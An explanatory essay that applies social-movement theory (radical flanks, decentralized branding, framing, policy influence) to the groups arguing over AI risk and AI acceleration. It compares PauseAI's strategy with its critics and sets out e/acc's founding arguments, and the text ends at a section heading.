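# Radical Flanks, Decentralized Branding and Policy Influence in the Debates over AI Risk and AI Acceleration

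## The sociological ideas and the groups involved

A radical flank is the part of a social movement that outsiders see as more extreme than the rest. The movement's moderates are the people on the same side whom outsiders see as more legitimate (the word is relative and implies no praise). The radical flank effect is the help (a positive effect) or harm (a negative effect) that the radicals bring to the moderates. Sociologists developed these ideas by studying the American women's and civil rights movements of the 1960s and 1970s. The ideas apply equally well to the debate over artificial intelligence, in which some people want to slow or regulate the most advanced systems and others want to build them faster. Both camps have moderate and radical wings, and both use slogans that no particular group owns.

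### Radical flanks

The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. She used it for the more revolutionary women's groups, "against which other feminist organizations and individuals could appear respectable". The presence of these groups changes how the public sees the others, even though the others have done nothing new.

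Herbert Haines, a sociologist, gave the effect its name and made the first systematic study of it in the 1980s, using the civil rights movement. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, describes the method of his 1988 book. Haines ranged seven organizations from moderate to radical, with the National Urban League at one end and the Student Non-Violent Coordinating Committee at the other, and followed the money that each took in from outside givers up to 1970. A rise in the moderates' income counted as help from the radicals, a fall as harm. (It rose, though his figures had large holes in them.)

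In *Radical Flank Effects*, a later encyclopedia entry, Haines describes the effect as arising among radicals, moderates and people outside the movement, such as donors, officials and voters. Those outsiders also decide who counts as radical, based on how legitimate they find a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. The label therefore varies by audience and changes over time. Haines places the NAACP on the moderate side of his range, but Morgan, citing Haines's book, notes that people had once called it radical.

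A group can be radical in its objectives, rhetoric or tactics without being radical in all three. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025) gives examples of each. PauseAI, a network of local protest groups, has a radical objective, a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems, but it pursues this through small demonstrations and has publicly committed to acting lawfully. Stop AI is radical in its tactics as well, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Rhetoric alone can also be considered too radical. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, hired a director of public engagement in 2025 and soon parted ways with him because he had earlier described burning down AI labs as the "proper reaction" to the risks.

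In an article from the same year as her book, Freeman (1975) raised an early objection to a single scale, complaining that "reformist" and "radical" were convenient words that revealed nothing relevant about the branches of the women's movement. Some groups called reformist had platforms that would have changed society beyond recognition, while those called radical mostly did educational work.

The political scientist Devashree Gupta pointed out in 2002 that radicals can gain or lose too, and that their results can differ from those of the moderates. A government may make a small concession to the moderates in order to leave the radicals with nothing. The usual definition counts this as a positive flank effect, even though the radicals gain nothing. Two experiments in *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, support looking at both groups. The presence of radicals raised support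 for the moderates in one experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the other.

### Groups without leaders, names without owners

A leaderless organization acts collectively without a formal body that can decide, speak or impose discipline for the whole. The women's movement had one leaderless branch and one formally organized branch. The National Organization for Women, founded in 1966, belonged to the formal branch and had elected officers, a board and bylaws. The younger, leaderless branch, according to Freeman, consisted of thousands of groups of five to thirty women, connected by little more than feminist publications, letters and travelling friends. These groups formed and dissolved so quickly that no one could keep count. A few cities had coordinating committees, but these had no power over the groups they served.

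Groups without official leaders can still have informal ones. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay written from inside the women's liberation movement, Freeman (1972) argued that any group that lasts develops a structure, and that its members can choose only whether to make it formal. If they don't, circles of friends end up making the decisions, and the other members cannot vote them out because nobody elected them.

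Publicity made this worse. Reporters wanted to know what the movement thought, found no official spokesperson, and turned to women who had already caught the public eye, whom Freeman called "stars". The movement had not appointed these women, so it could not dismiss them, and other members often attacked them for a role they had never asked for. Freeman accepted that an informal group can get things done under fairly narrow conditions: it has one definite task, its members are few and alike, they talk constantly, and no job depends on a single person's skill.

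Decentralized branding means that anyone may use a name, slogan or symbol without joining an organization or asking permission. It is separate from an organization's chain of command. Black Lives Matter, for example, is the name of a movement that includes a formal organization, the Black Lives Matter Global Network, which PolitiFact identifies as a charity incorporated in Delaware. The network has chapters, and membership may bring them money. But people with no ties to the network also organize protests under the name, as The Conversation describes. The Associated Press style entry that WashU passes on to its writers counts only 16 affiliates of the network among the many groups that use the name. Even if the network had a president with absolute authority over all 16, people outside it could use the name as freely as before.

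A group can therefore control its members but not the use of its name, or the reverse. Stop AI, an example from the AI debate, grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag, according to Transformer. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most mental work.) Stop AI now has founders and official statements, but its supporters also put a stop-sign emoji beside their names on social media, which they can do without being members.

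### Frames and how they spread

A frame is a way of describing an issue that presents it as a problem with a culprit and a remedy. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a survey of the research, describes three parts of framing. Diagnosis covers what is wrong and who is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for carrying it out. The call to act gives sympathizers a reason to join in.

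Allies can disagree over any of these. Activists against nuclear weapons in the 1980s agreed on the danger but split over what to blame, including moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism and either superpower. American opponents of the death penalty came to form two wings over the remedy, with one working for abolition and the other, made up of litigators, trying to save clients one at a time. The call to act can also backfire. Benford found that when the nuclear campaigners dwelt on how severe and urgent the threat was, they felt less able to do anything about it, and they compensated by appealing to duty.

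*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) shows how differently groups can frame the same technology. One faction holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules on the companies at the frontier. The technology investors see AI as a source of abundance and regulation as the danger, because in their view it protects established firms and helps China. They want a single federal law. A third faction objects less to the technology than to the people who control it, and wants to make the industry's campaign money a liability for any politician who benefits from it. The factions differ in their diagnosis of the problem, so more facts about what the systems can do would not necessarily settle their disagreements.

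Frame diffusion is the adoption of a frame by people outside the group that first used it, often with a changed meaning. Benford and Snow distinguish between borrowers adapting a frame to their own situation and originators tailoring it to an audience they want to win over. Gay and lesbian activists did the first when they borrowed the women's movement's claim that all women are at risk of violence at all times, and applied it to gay people and anyone an attacker might presume to be gay. A frame can spread widely without its first users getting what they wanted. A senator who borrows the language of AI catastrophe to oppose a data center has helped to spread the frame, though perhaps not the remedy its first users proposed.

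### Policy influence in four stages

Policy influence here means a change in the agenda, text, vote or enforcement of a policy that would not have happened without the group. These four stages come from *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), which calls them agenda setting, legislative content, passage and implementation. If a state bill would require AI companies to report serious accidents, for example, a group could influence the agenda by getting a committee to take up the subject, and the text by getting the reporting deadline shortened from thirty days to three. It could influence the vote by persuading two wavering legislators, and enforcement by winning the agency a budget to read the reports. A group may have a great deal of influence at one stage and none at the next. According to the evidence the paper reviews, protest has the most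 influence at the agenda stage.

A group's influence is distinct from its success. Older research, above all that of the sociologist William Gamson, measured success by whether a group had achieved its stated aims. This works fairly well for a movement with one clear goal, such as votes for women. But a group with sweeping aims can fail to achieve them and still win a good deal for the people it claims to represent. Another group may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to its own efforts. Some groups provoke a backlash that leaves their cause worse off.

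The "would not have come about" part of the definition is hard to establish because policy is made by executives, legislators, administrators and judges, who each answer to many pressures besides movements. Scholars also disagree about how much movements matter in general. Amenta and colleagues cite some who credit them with most important political changes and others who think they rarely have influence. Amenta and colleagues also exclude business lobbies from their definition of a movement, because the people behind them already have political power. By that definition, the investors who campaign for faster AI are not a movement, but one can still ask what would have happened without them.

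### The groups

Campaigners often describe their strategies as an inside game, which seeks change from within companies, government and expert bodies, or an outside game, which puts public pressure on them.

Safety researchers and think tanks mostly try to influence policy from the inside. Much of this camp grew out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that by 2019 the movement's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century. The most influential funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The camp also has money for elections. Gage reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that backs binding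 rules for AI developers.

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit whose open letter of March 2023 inspired the call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Transformer discloses that the institute funds its publisher and that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Both facts are relevant when Transformer writes about groups that these funders support or that criticize them.

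ControlAI, which started in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI company Conjecture, is the most professional of the campaign groups. It runs advertising and holds no demonstrations, though it once hired a blimp to fly over an international AI summit. Its best-known achievement is getting members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

PauseAI holds demonstrations. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023 and leads its international coordinating group. PauseAI US is a separate group led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. Because the two groups share a name, people may credit or blame both for one group's statements or mistakes.

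Stop AI practises civil disobedience. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI is about as hostile to the established safety organizations as to the AI companies. For example, one of its protesters took the stage at an effective altruism conference to call a speaker a murderer.

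On the other side, supporters of e/acc (effective accelerationism) favour the fastest possible technological progress. E/acc is an online label and outlook that has been in use since 2022, and people join by using the label.

The venture-capital lobby is formally organized, unlike the loose e/acc movement. Its main vehicle is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage lists its large donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm a16z, at $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, at $25 million together. The network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Its main goal is preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on AI.

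AI populists see the main problem as who controls AI and who pays for it, and they attack the industry's political spending. Their two groups that spend on candidates are Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI-industry employees and on unions of teachers and professors, and Tomorrow Together, led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. A third group, Who Decides, organizes but does not spend on candidates.

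MAGA populists are the Donald Trump supporters who distrust the technology companies. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists their worries as lost jobs, power in the hands of a small elite, and the effects on children and local communities. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is a prominent voice among them. They had no super PAC of their own in 2026, and they do not have the president's support. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) treats Trump's order on AI as a gift to economic elites at the expense of consumer protections that populists would want. It is also unclear who speaks for them. A group called Humans First says that it represents the MAGA base, but Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites a source who says that nobody in the group has access to or influence in the White House.

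### Timeline

- **2022:** The label e/acc begins to circulate online.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a pause.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on AI risk with the backing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- **2023:** Joep Meindertsma founds PauseAI, and ControlAI starts work.
- **2024:** Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter found Stop AI.
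- **September 2025:** Three people, Reichstadter among them, go on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices.
- **November 2025:** OpenAI reportedly locks down its offices after threats from a person with links to Stop AI.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **November 3, 2026:** The United States holds midterm elections, and Democrats flip more than 40 House seats.
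- **December 3, 2026:** Post-election spending reports fall due at the Federal Election Commission.

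## Experts inside or crowds outside: the dispute among people who fear advanced AI

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous may disagree about whether the public should help them deal with it. Some trust experts with access to officials and companies, and worry that a popular movement would waste that access. Others think that even fully convincing an official may not give her a reason to act.

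Two essays set out these positions. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a movement would probably do more harm than good. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes argued the opposite in June 2026 in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which is also a fundraising appeal. Fournes became chief executive of PauseAI's international organization after a change of leadership in December 2025, and the founder, Joep Meindertsma, now sits on its board.

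### Why Leicht opposes a movement

Campaigners were just starting to organize when Leicht wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had warned about AI for years, were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a PauseAI campaign against Google DeepMind had made headlines in Britain. Leicht expected the new movement to stray from its aims and to weaken the sympathy that safety advocates already had from much of the public and the respect they had from experts.

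He begins by arguing that most people who want AI regulated did not reach that view through the arguments about losing control of advanced systems. Organizers would have to recruit them through fear for their jobs, concern for the environment or dislike of technology companies, with a message simple enough for all of them. The evidence mostly supports him. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. In a comment under the essay by da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances.

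People in a movement commit themselves to a specific demand and judge their success by it, so changing the demand can feel like betrayal. But safety policy has to change when the technology does. Suppose a movement had formed around strict rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If companies then learned to make models more capable by using extra computation while the model answers a question, the threshold would miss some of the most dangerous systems, and the organizers would have to ask their members to campaign for something else. Leicht thought such demands were already unworkable by 2025. He also thought the measures that safety groups were actually pursuing, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, were too small to rally a crowd.

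Movements sometimes change their demands, and he explains why this one would find it harder. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so as they move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, they can show that they are still working on the same problem. Campaigners on AI risk would struggle to show this because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories might make things worse, for example if a company stopped selling its most advanced model but kept using it internally, where outsiders could see less of it.

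A politician who hears only that people want AI regulated could then satisfy the movement by regulating whatever part of it is easiest and taking the credit. Meanwhile, other causes, which have clearer stories and more obvious villains, would draw members away from safety.

Da Rui and Fournes agree that a movement cannot rally behind a list of carefully hedged policies, and they chose the pause because it is simple. They call it an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared.

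A demand as simple as a pause gives some protection against capture, because other causes cannot easily add their own wishes to it. It protects less against obsolescence, because a movement that had selected its members for believing in a pause would struggle to drop the idea. But a pause depends less on technical detail than a computing threshold does, so negotiators could redefine which systems it covers without asking members to support a new demand.

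PauseAI relies on rules to guard against drift. National chapters sign a common charter and code of conduct and refer important press requests upwards, and the international organization can withdraw their licence to use the name. These rules do not bind the groups that PauseAI marches with. In February 2026, PauseAI and groups concerned about present-day harms organized a march of about 300 people past AI companies' offices in London. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the call to attend had reached well beyond the people who follow AI news. Da Rui and Fournes write that those who came because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards. Someone who was there disputed this, replying that people sat at tables and listed their worries, that the organizers had agreed on the demand for a pause beforehand, and that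 PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. This is one person's account, but it is detailed and comes from a sympathizer who was considering a donation. It suggests that broadening the march weakened its message somewhat.

### Sponsored support and guilt by association

Leicht thinks even a failed movement would do damage. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He credits this partly to opposition from the populist right, whose public faces were Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn and which looked genuine to other politicians. If safety donors had spent the previous months organizing that opposition, he argues, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as bought. He thinks PauseAI's part in the campaign avoided this problem only because it was so much smaller than Bannon's.

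The argument is that a politician cares about 5,000 campaigners mainly as evidence that a much larger group feels the same way, rather than for their own votes. They are weaker evidence of this if a donor assembled them.

Donors have since done some of what Leicht warned about. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes sponsored social media posts and an eight-week fellowship that required online creators to devote 60% of their content during that time to AI's impact on society. Transformer reports that Marc Andreessen has called such efforts "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". But Andreessen already opposed the safety groups, and Leicht's argument depends on undecided politicians drawing the same conclusion, which neither report shows.

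Da Rui and Fournes think that officials look mainly at how many people write to them and how much those people care. They draw on Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who held that leaders respond to worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view clumsy letters do no harm, since the experts make the argument and the letters only show that voters care. PauseAI's own emailing tool weakens this point a little, because it lets a supporter send a personalized message in under a minute, which is weaker evidence of commitment than a letter that took an evening to write.

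The other kind of damage is guilt by association. Few people outside the field know what AI safety researchers do, so a protest may be the first thing they hear about it. Opponents will look for ties between the protesters and the serious organizations, and they will find shared donors. Leicht accepts the finding from research on radical flanks that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly distinct, but he doubts that this could happen when the same small community has set up both.

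He would prefer several narrow groups, each able to speak credibly for part of the public. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws about child sexual abuse material. Others might represent artists on copyright or workers on jobs. Such groups have little reason to drift from their issue, because it is why their members joined. Their mistakes also would not reflect badly on AI safety.

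Several of Leicht's premises are empirical claims about what brings people into a movement, whether organizers can hold a demand steady, whether officials discount sponsored support and whether outsiders can tell groups apart. He supports them mostly with analogies. The moratorium is his best case, but it shows that unsponsored support worked, and the claim that sponsored support would have failed is a guess. Another premise, that good AI rules will need frequent revision, is a judgement about policy. Someone who believes a pause is the right policy will see much less harm in a movement that can ask for only one thing.

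### PauseAI's case for an organized public

Da Rui and Fournes begin with an imaginary member of the European Parliament. An expert briefs her on catastrophic risk, and she more or less believes it. She does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and none of her voters have mentioned the subject. They say they encountered a real case in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, told them at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed more public support.

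Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money in a year when everyone else does can blame the market and keep clients who would have left if the manager alone had lost money. Sharing the common opinion is therefore safer than being right early, so a politician who privately worries about AI has good reason to keep quiet until enough respectable people have said the same thing. An organized constituency is supposed to make it safe to speak up sooner.

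Leicht might answer that the public is already worried, but worry puts no pressure on anyone unless people voice it. In the comments, a co-founder of PauseAI's Australian chapter says a politician's staffer told him that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. He found this hard to believe at the time, because surveys showed that about four-fifths of people were concerned about the technology's downsides. He later concluded that most concerned people do not write to their representatives.

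Support for building public power also comes from people who care more about AI's present harms than about extinction. Amba Kak is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that has long concentrated on government policy. She says in the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that policy levers will fail unless power is built from below. Some safety researchers have criticized their own field on similar grounds. Transformer reports that insularity was among the most common complaints in a survey of 17 prominent experts about the safety community's mistakes. Leicht himself told the magazine that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution.

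Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reached a conclusion close to PauseAI's. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, describe a civil society response that is small, concentrated in rich countries and split between those who work on present harms and those who work on extinction. They estimate that less than 0.1% of global AI funding goes to civic safety initiatives. They recommend more coordination and more money for organizing the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes their reasoning that social movements may suit a technology that develops quickly and unpredictably.

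Social Change Lab was less confident that a movement would form. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article by one of its staff published in Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, lists five things that movements need: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. On AI, there were some grievances and a partial opening, but no triggering event or widely recognized leader, and most people liked their chatbots too much to be angry. The lab also has a financial interest in the question, since its funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, asked for $52,750 to test messages about AI.

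### Windows, and whether gains last

A public mandate is only one of five conditions that da Rui and Fournes set for an international pause. Experts must agree that a pause is the responsible course. Several major powers must want it enough to make staying out unattractive. Somebody must have worked out the treaty and how to check compliance. An organization must also be ready to turn public alarm into political action when a sudden event creates an opportunity. PauseAI offers to work on the mandate, the political will and the readiness, and leaves the rest to others.

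The idea of a window comes from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe a "moment of the whirlwind" in which far more people take part than a movement normally has. Only an organization that already exists can make use of it. Later in 2026, Fournes, in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, announced that such a moment had come and urged people to spend the next few days contacting journalists and politicians. He also wrote that the existing organizations were short of capacity. That is awkward for anyone who wants to test the theory. If a window closes without a new law, critics can say that popular pressure does not work, and PauseAI can say that it never had the money to apply any. (It had spent under $600,000 in about three years.)

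The US government's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, is a harder case for PauseAI. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, pointed out that the ban came about without visible public support. Fournes conceded that officials sometimes act without such support, but argued more narrowly that they will not adopt a lasting international agreement without it, because the agreement would restrain both a powerful industry and governments that want to stay ahead. He added that when an executive acts overnight without public backing, a different executive can reverse the decision just as quickly.

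President Trump's rescission of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, one of the insiders' gains, fits this argument. But a law can also lose its force while the public still supports it, and any successor could have cancelled Biden's order because it was an executive act. Supporting Fournes's claim would require comparing measures of the same legal kind, some with a public campaign behind them and some without. Da Rui and Fournes also acknowledge, as a counterexample, that countries reached earlier international moratoria, including one on human cloning, without a strong constituency. They reply that far more money and national ambition are pushing AI forward, which is plausible but means that they cannot use those treaties as precedents.

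Geography is another difficulty. The leading AI companies are mostly American, with Chinese ones behind them, and PauseAI's international federation works in neither country (PauseAI US is separate). One commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely if American policymakers pushed for it rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers answered that a country friendly with both powers might propose terms that neither could accept from the other.

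### Dividing the work

One way to reconcile the two strategies is to give them to different people. Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme by Bill Moyer, a movement strategist, who thought that lasting movements need four roles:

- **Citizens** make the concern respectable. In AI these include prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and people who explain the science to the public.
- **Change agents** organize the concerned public, which is the job PauseAI claims.
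- **Reformers** draft policy and brief politicians, as ControlAI does.
- **Rebels** force the issue onto the agenda through defiance.

The paper calls this a practitioner's heuristic. In practice, the roles overlap. PauseAI's German chapter also does reformers' work. It has its own lobbyist and has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

Under the scheme, some people deliberately keep their distance from others. According to Fournes, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, keeps some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle position. PauseAI goes without a famous supporter, but Bengio can talk to officials who would not meet a protester. The arrangement also supports part of Leicht's argument, because Bengio would not need to keep his distance if association with PauseAI did him no harm.

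The commenter from CeSIA saw a wider pattern in which people seemed to agree with PauseAI's ideas but did not want to be seen with the group. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes attributed the gap to the institute's greater reach, noting that it spent $17 million in 2024. Both explanations could be true, and signature counts cannot show how much each contributed. Showing similar groups of people the same statement, attributed to a different organization in each group, could help separate the two.

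One safety advocate, whom Holly Elmore had repeatedly attacked online, wrote under the essay that he would give PauseAI nothing while it shared a name with PauseAI US. He knew that the two were separate organizations. If the distinction didn't matter to him, it is unlikely to matter much to a busy legislator.

Leicht is also less attached to the existing insiders than his essay might suggest. In *The Flood*, he complains that a handful of organizations with a narrow set of tactics dominate AI safety policy in Washington. He and PauseAI both want more kinds of groups, but they disagree over whether one of those groups should be a mass movement with AI safety in its name.

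### Three separate claims

Arguments about radicals in AI safety often treat three claims as one: that a popular movement should exist, that it should include people who break the law, and that moderates should refuse to condemn those people. Someone can accept the first and reject the other two, as PauseAI nearly does.

Da Rui and Fournes say that radical activists, who widen the range of ideas people will discuss, have a place alongside the other roles. But PauseAI itself still bans lawbreaking, and the two promise to dissociate themselves publicly from anyone who advocates violence. They describe an association with violence as "catastrophic" if the group does not act on it quickly.

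The main arguments for including lawbreakers are that they help a movement get attention and bargain. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come every day and be "actually annoying". His protest was lawful, so a group can become much more disruptive without breaking the law. People who do break the law may still reject violence. Martin Luther King Jr., whom many now remember as the moderate alternative to Malcolm X, led illegal demonstrations and defended them from a jail cell.

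According to the bargaining argument, officials will compromise with a peaceful group if they fear that its members would otherwise leave for a more dangerous one. This gives moderates a reason to condemn the radicals, because officials have to believe that the peaceful group is a real alternative, and they are less likely to if it makes excuses for the dangerous one. Leicht's point about distinctness supports the same conclusion. Anyone who wants moderates to keep silent therefore needs another argument, perhaps that public quarrels would split a small movement, and would have to show that it outweighs the reasons for condemning the radicals.

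Accepting only the first claim does not remove the risk. As Transformer notes, a movement that broadens its appeal inevitably loses some control over what individuals do in its name. PauseAI can expel a member who breaks its rules, but newspapers may already have reported the member's link to the group.

### Insulate Britain and the abolitionists

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab offers Insulate Britain as an example of radicals who helped their cause. In autumn 2021 the group blocked the M25 and other major roads to demand that the government insulate the country's homes. Drivers were furious, and the group declared the campaign a failure. But according to Transformer's account of the lab's research, the protests greatly raised the profile of home insulation, which helped more moderate groups gain traction and win real policy changes.

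The first half of this holds up well. Peace News also says the road blocks brought some welcome attention to insulation. The London Economic reports a YouGov poll in which six in ten adults opposed the protests and 64% thought such disruption hindered the cause. But the 64% figure measures what people believed about the effect, and people who resent a protest can still start talking about its subject.

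The policy changes are harder to credit to the protesters. The government published a heat and buildings strategy in October 2021, weeks after the protests began, but according to The Independent's *Could the policing bill stifle Insulate Britain and other disruptive climate protests?* had been working on it for two years. Peace News says the parts on insulation mostly recycled existing policy. Insulate Britain later told The Eco Experts, for *Half of Brits disagree with the protest tactics of Insulate Britain*, that both the government and the opposition had since promised to insulate homes, but by then Russia had invaded Ukraine and energy prices had soared. CAST's *Labour’s Warm Homes Plan* explains that the government cited the £42 billion cost of earlier energy support in its January 2026 plan to spend £15 billion on home upgrades. That expense gave the government a reason to insulate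 homes even without the protests. The protests probably influenced the agenda, but the evidence that they influenced the policies is weak.

The example fits a pause in AI development less well than it fits modest measures that most people already like, such as rules on testing or transparency. Berglund and Hayes, in *Insulate Britain*, thought annoyance with protesters was unlikely to turn people against insulation, since it saves households money. The benefit of a pause, by contrast, is a disaster that does not happen. Many people also like AI products, and a rich industry is ready to argue against a pause, so annoyance with the protesters could more easily turn into annoyance with the proposal. Radicals might help moderates win the modest measures while doing nothing for the pause they are asking for.

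Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against slavery. Its founders included former slaves, members of Parliament, lawyers and religious leaders, who lobbied lawmakers while building popular support. Slavery was profitable and deeply embedded in the economy, but "they did it anyway," Miller told Transformer. The campaign is decent evidence that inside and outside work can coexist. It also weakens Leicht's claim about fixed demands, because it won a ban on the slave trade first and the abolition of slavery later. However, the second demand was a larger version of the first, which is easier to explain to supporters than a new technical threshold.

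The comparison with abolition is less encouraging about timing. The law against the slave trade came twenty years after the abolition committee was founded in 1787, and full abolition took about three decades more. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years cannot wait that long. They also have no witnesses like the former slaves who could describe what had been done to them, because the extinction they fear has not happened.

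### What evidence could change minds

The two strategies lead to different predictions. Experiments, the policy record and election results can test some of them.

| Question | What Leicht's view predicts | What PauseAI's view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders tell moderates from radicals? | People think less of a moderate group once they learn that it shares a cause or a donor with a radical one. | Support for the moderate group holds up, especially if it has condemned the radicals. |
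| Do politicians discount organized support? | They pay less attention to letters and calls after opponents reveal who funded the campaign. | They respond to large numbers of committed voters, whoever helped to organize them. |
| Does a demand survive growth? | Larger crowds ask for action on jobs or data centers, and the pause fades from view. | Newcomers arrive with other worries and adopt the pause as their demand. |
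| Do quiet gains last? | Rules that experts won through access survive about as well as rules with a campaign behind them. | Rules without a campaign behind them are the first to go when a government changes or the industry objects. |
| Does the issue pay at elections? | Candidates gain from general promises to regulate AI, and few voters check what the promises contain. | Candidates who back strict limits gain votes or money, and others notice. |

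## The case for acceleration under a label anyone can use

Leicht and PauseAI disagree about tactics, but both think advanced AI is dangerous enough to need special rules. Effective accelerationists worry more about the rules. They think slowing AI would deprive the world of a great deal of growth, and that whoever had the power to slow it could use that power to dominate everyone else. They spread this view under a name, e/acc, that people could add to a social media profile without accepting or even reading the founders' philosophy.

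### How it began

In early 2022 a few pseudonymous users were meeting in Twitter audio chats. One called himself Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, and another bayeslord. (Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, though the public did not learn this until December 2023.) They described the chats a year later to the investor Marc Andreessen, in a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Between five and twenty people would talk at three or four in the morning about the meaning of life and the future of civilization. They bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers, whom they saw as hall monitors. A participant known as Zesty coined the name "effective accelerationism" to tease the effective altruists.

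Verdon had a serious purpose too, which was to build a culture in which people felt good about making things. He had watched talented friends lose hope after reading about AI catastrophe. He also thought that engineers who ignore culture let other people decide which technologies the public will buy and vote for. He puts this as "memes are upstream of capital and technology" in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*.

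He announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", and several users replied to ask what e/acc was. A fuller answer came on July 10.

### The founders' argument

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter can rearrange itself to take in and use up more energy from its surroundings. They conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy.

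The founders then argue that life replicates because living things capture energy well and more copies of them capture more. Intelligence helps living things find resources. In their account, companies and states are larger organisms made up of many people, and in a capitalist economy resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilization as a whole. The founders therefore call capitalism a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to the philosopher Nick Land. They want to help this process along, and they expect it to carry intelligence beyond the Earth and eventually beyond biological bodies.

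Their case for markets rests partly on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they summarize as saying that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. A simple version for companies shows the idea. Suppose company *i* has a share *p_i* of an industry and grows at a constant rate *f_i*, so that the industry's average growth rate is *F* = Σ *p_i f_i*. Fast growers gain share at the expense of slow ones:

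d*p_i*/d*t* = *p_i*(*f_i* − *F*)

The average growth rate then changes at a speed equal to the variance:

d*F*/d*t* = Σ *p_i*(*f_i* − *F*)²

If half the industry grows by 10% a year and half does not grow at all, the average growth rate starts at 5% and rises by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year. If both halves grow by 5%, the average stays at 5%. A regulator who makes every company do the same thing removes the differences that let competition raise the average.

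This supports less than the founders want. "Fit" here means only "growing", so a fraud that spreads quickly counts as fit. The model also holds growth rates fixed and leaves out any accident that could destroy the whole industry and its customers, the kind AI safety researchers worry about.

Their other argument for markets is that regulators see only part of a complicated society and have to rely on simple models of it. Information also gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and if someone corrupts the people at the top, everything below them goes wrong too. Verdon's example in the conversation with Andreessen was the Covid pandemic, when American states could try different policies and learn from each other while China committed itself to one, though he gave no figures. This is a familiar and respectable case for markets and federalism, and it doesn't depend on the thermodynamics, so people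 who find that part absurd can still accept it. But the usual version makes an exception for harms to people who had no part in the deal, and the dispute over AI is largely about harms of that kind.

### Central control as the greater danger

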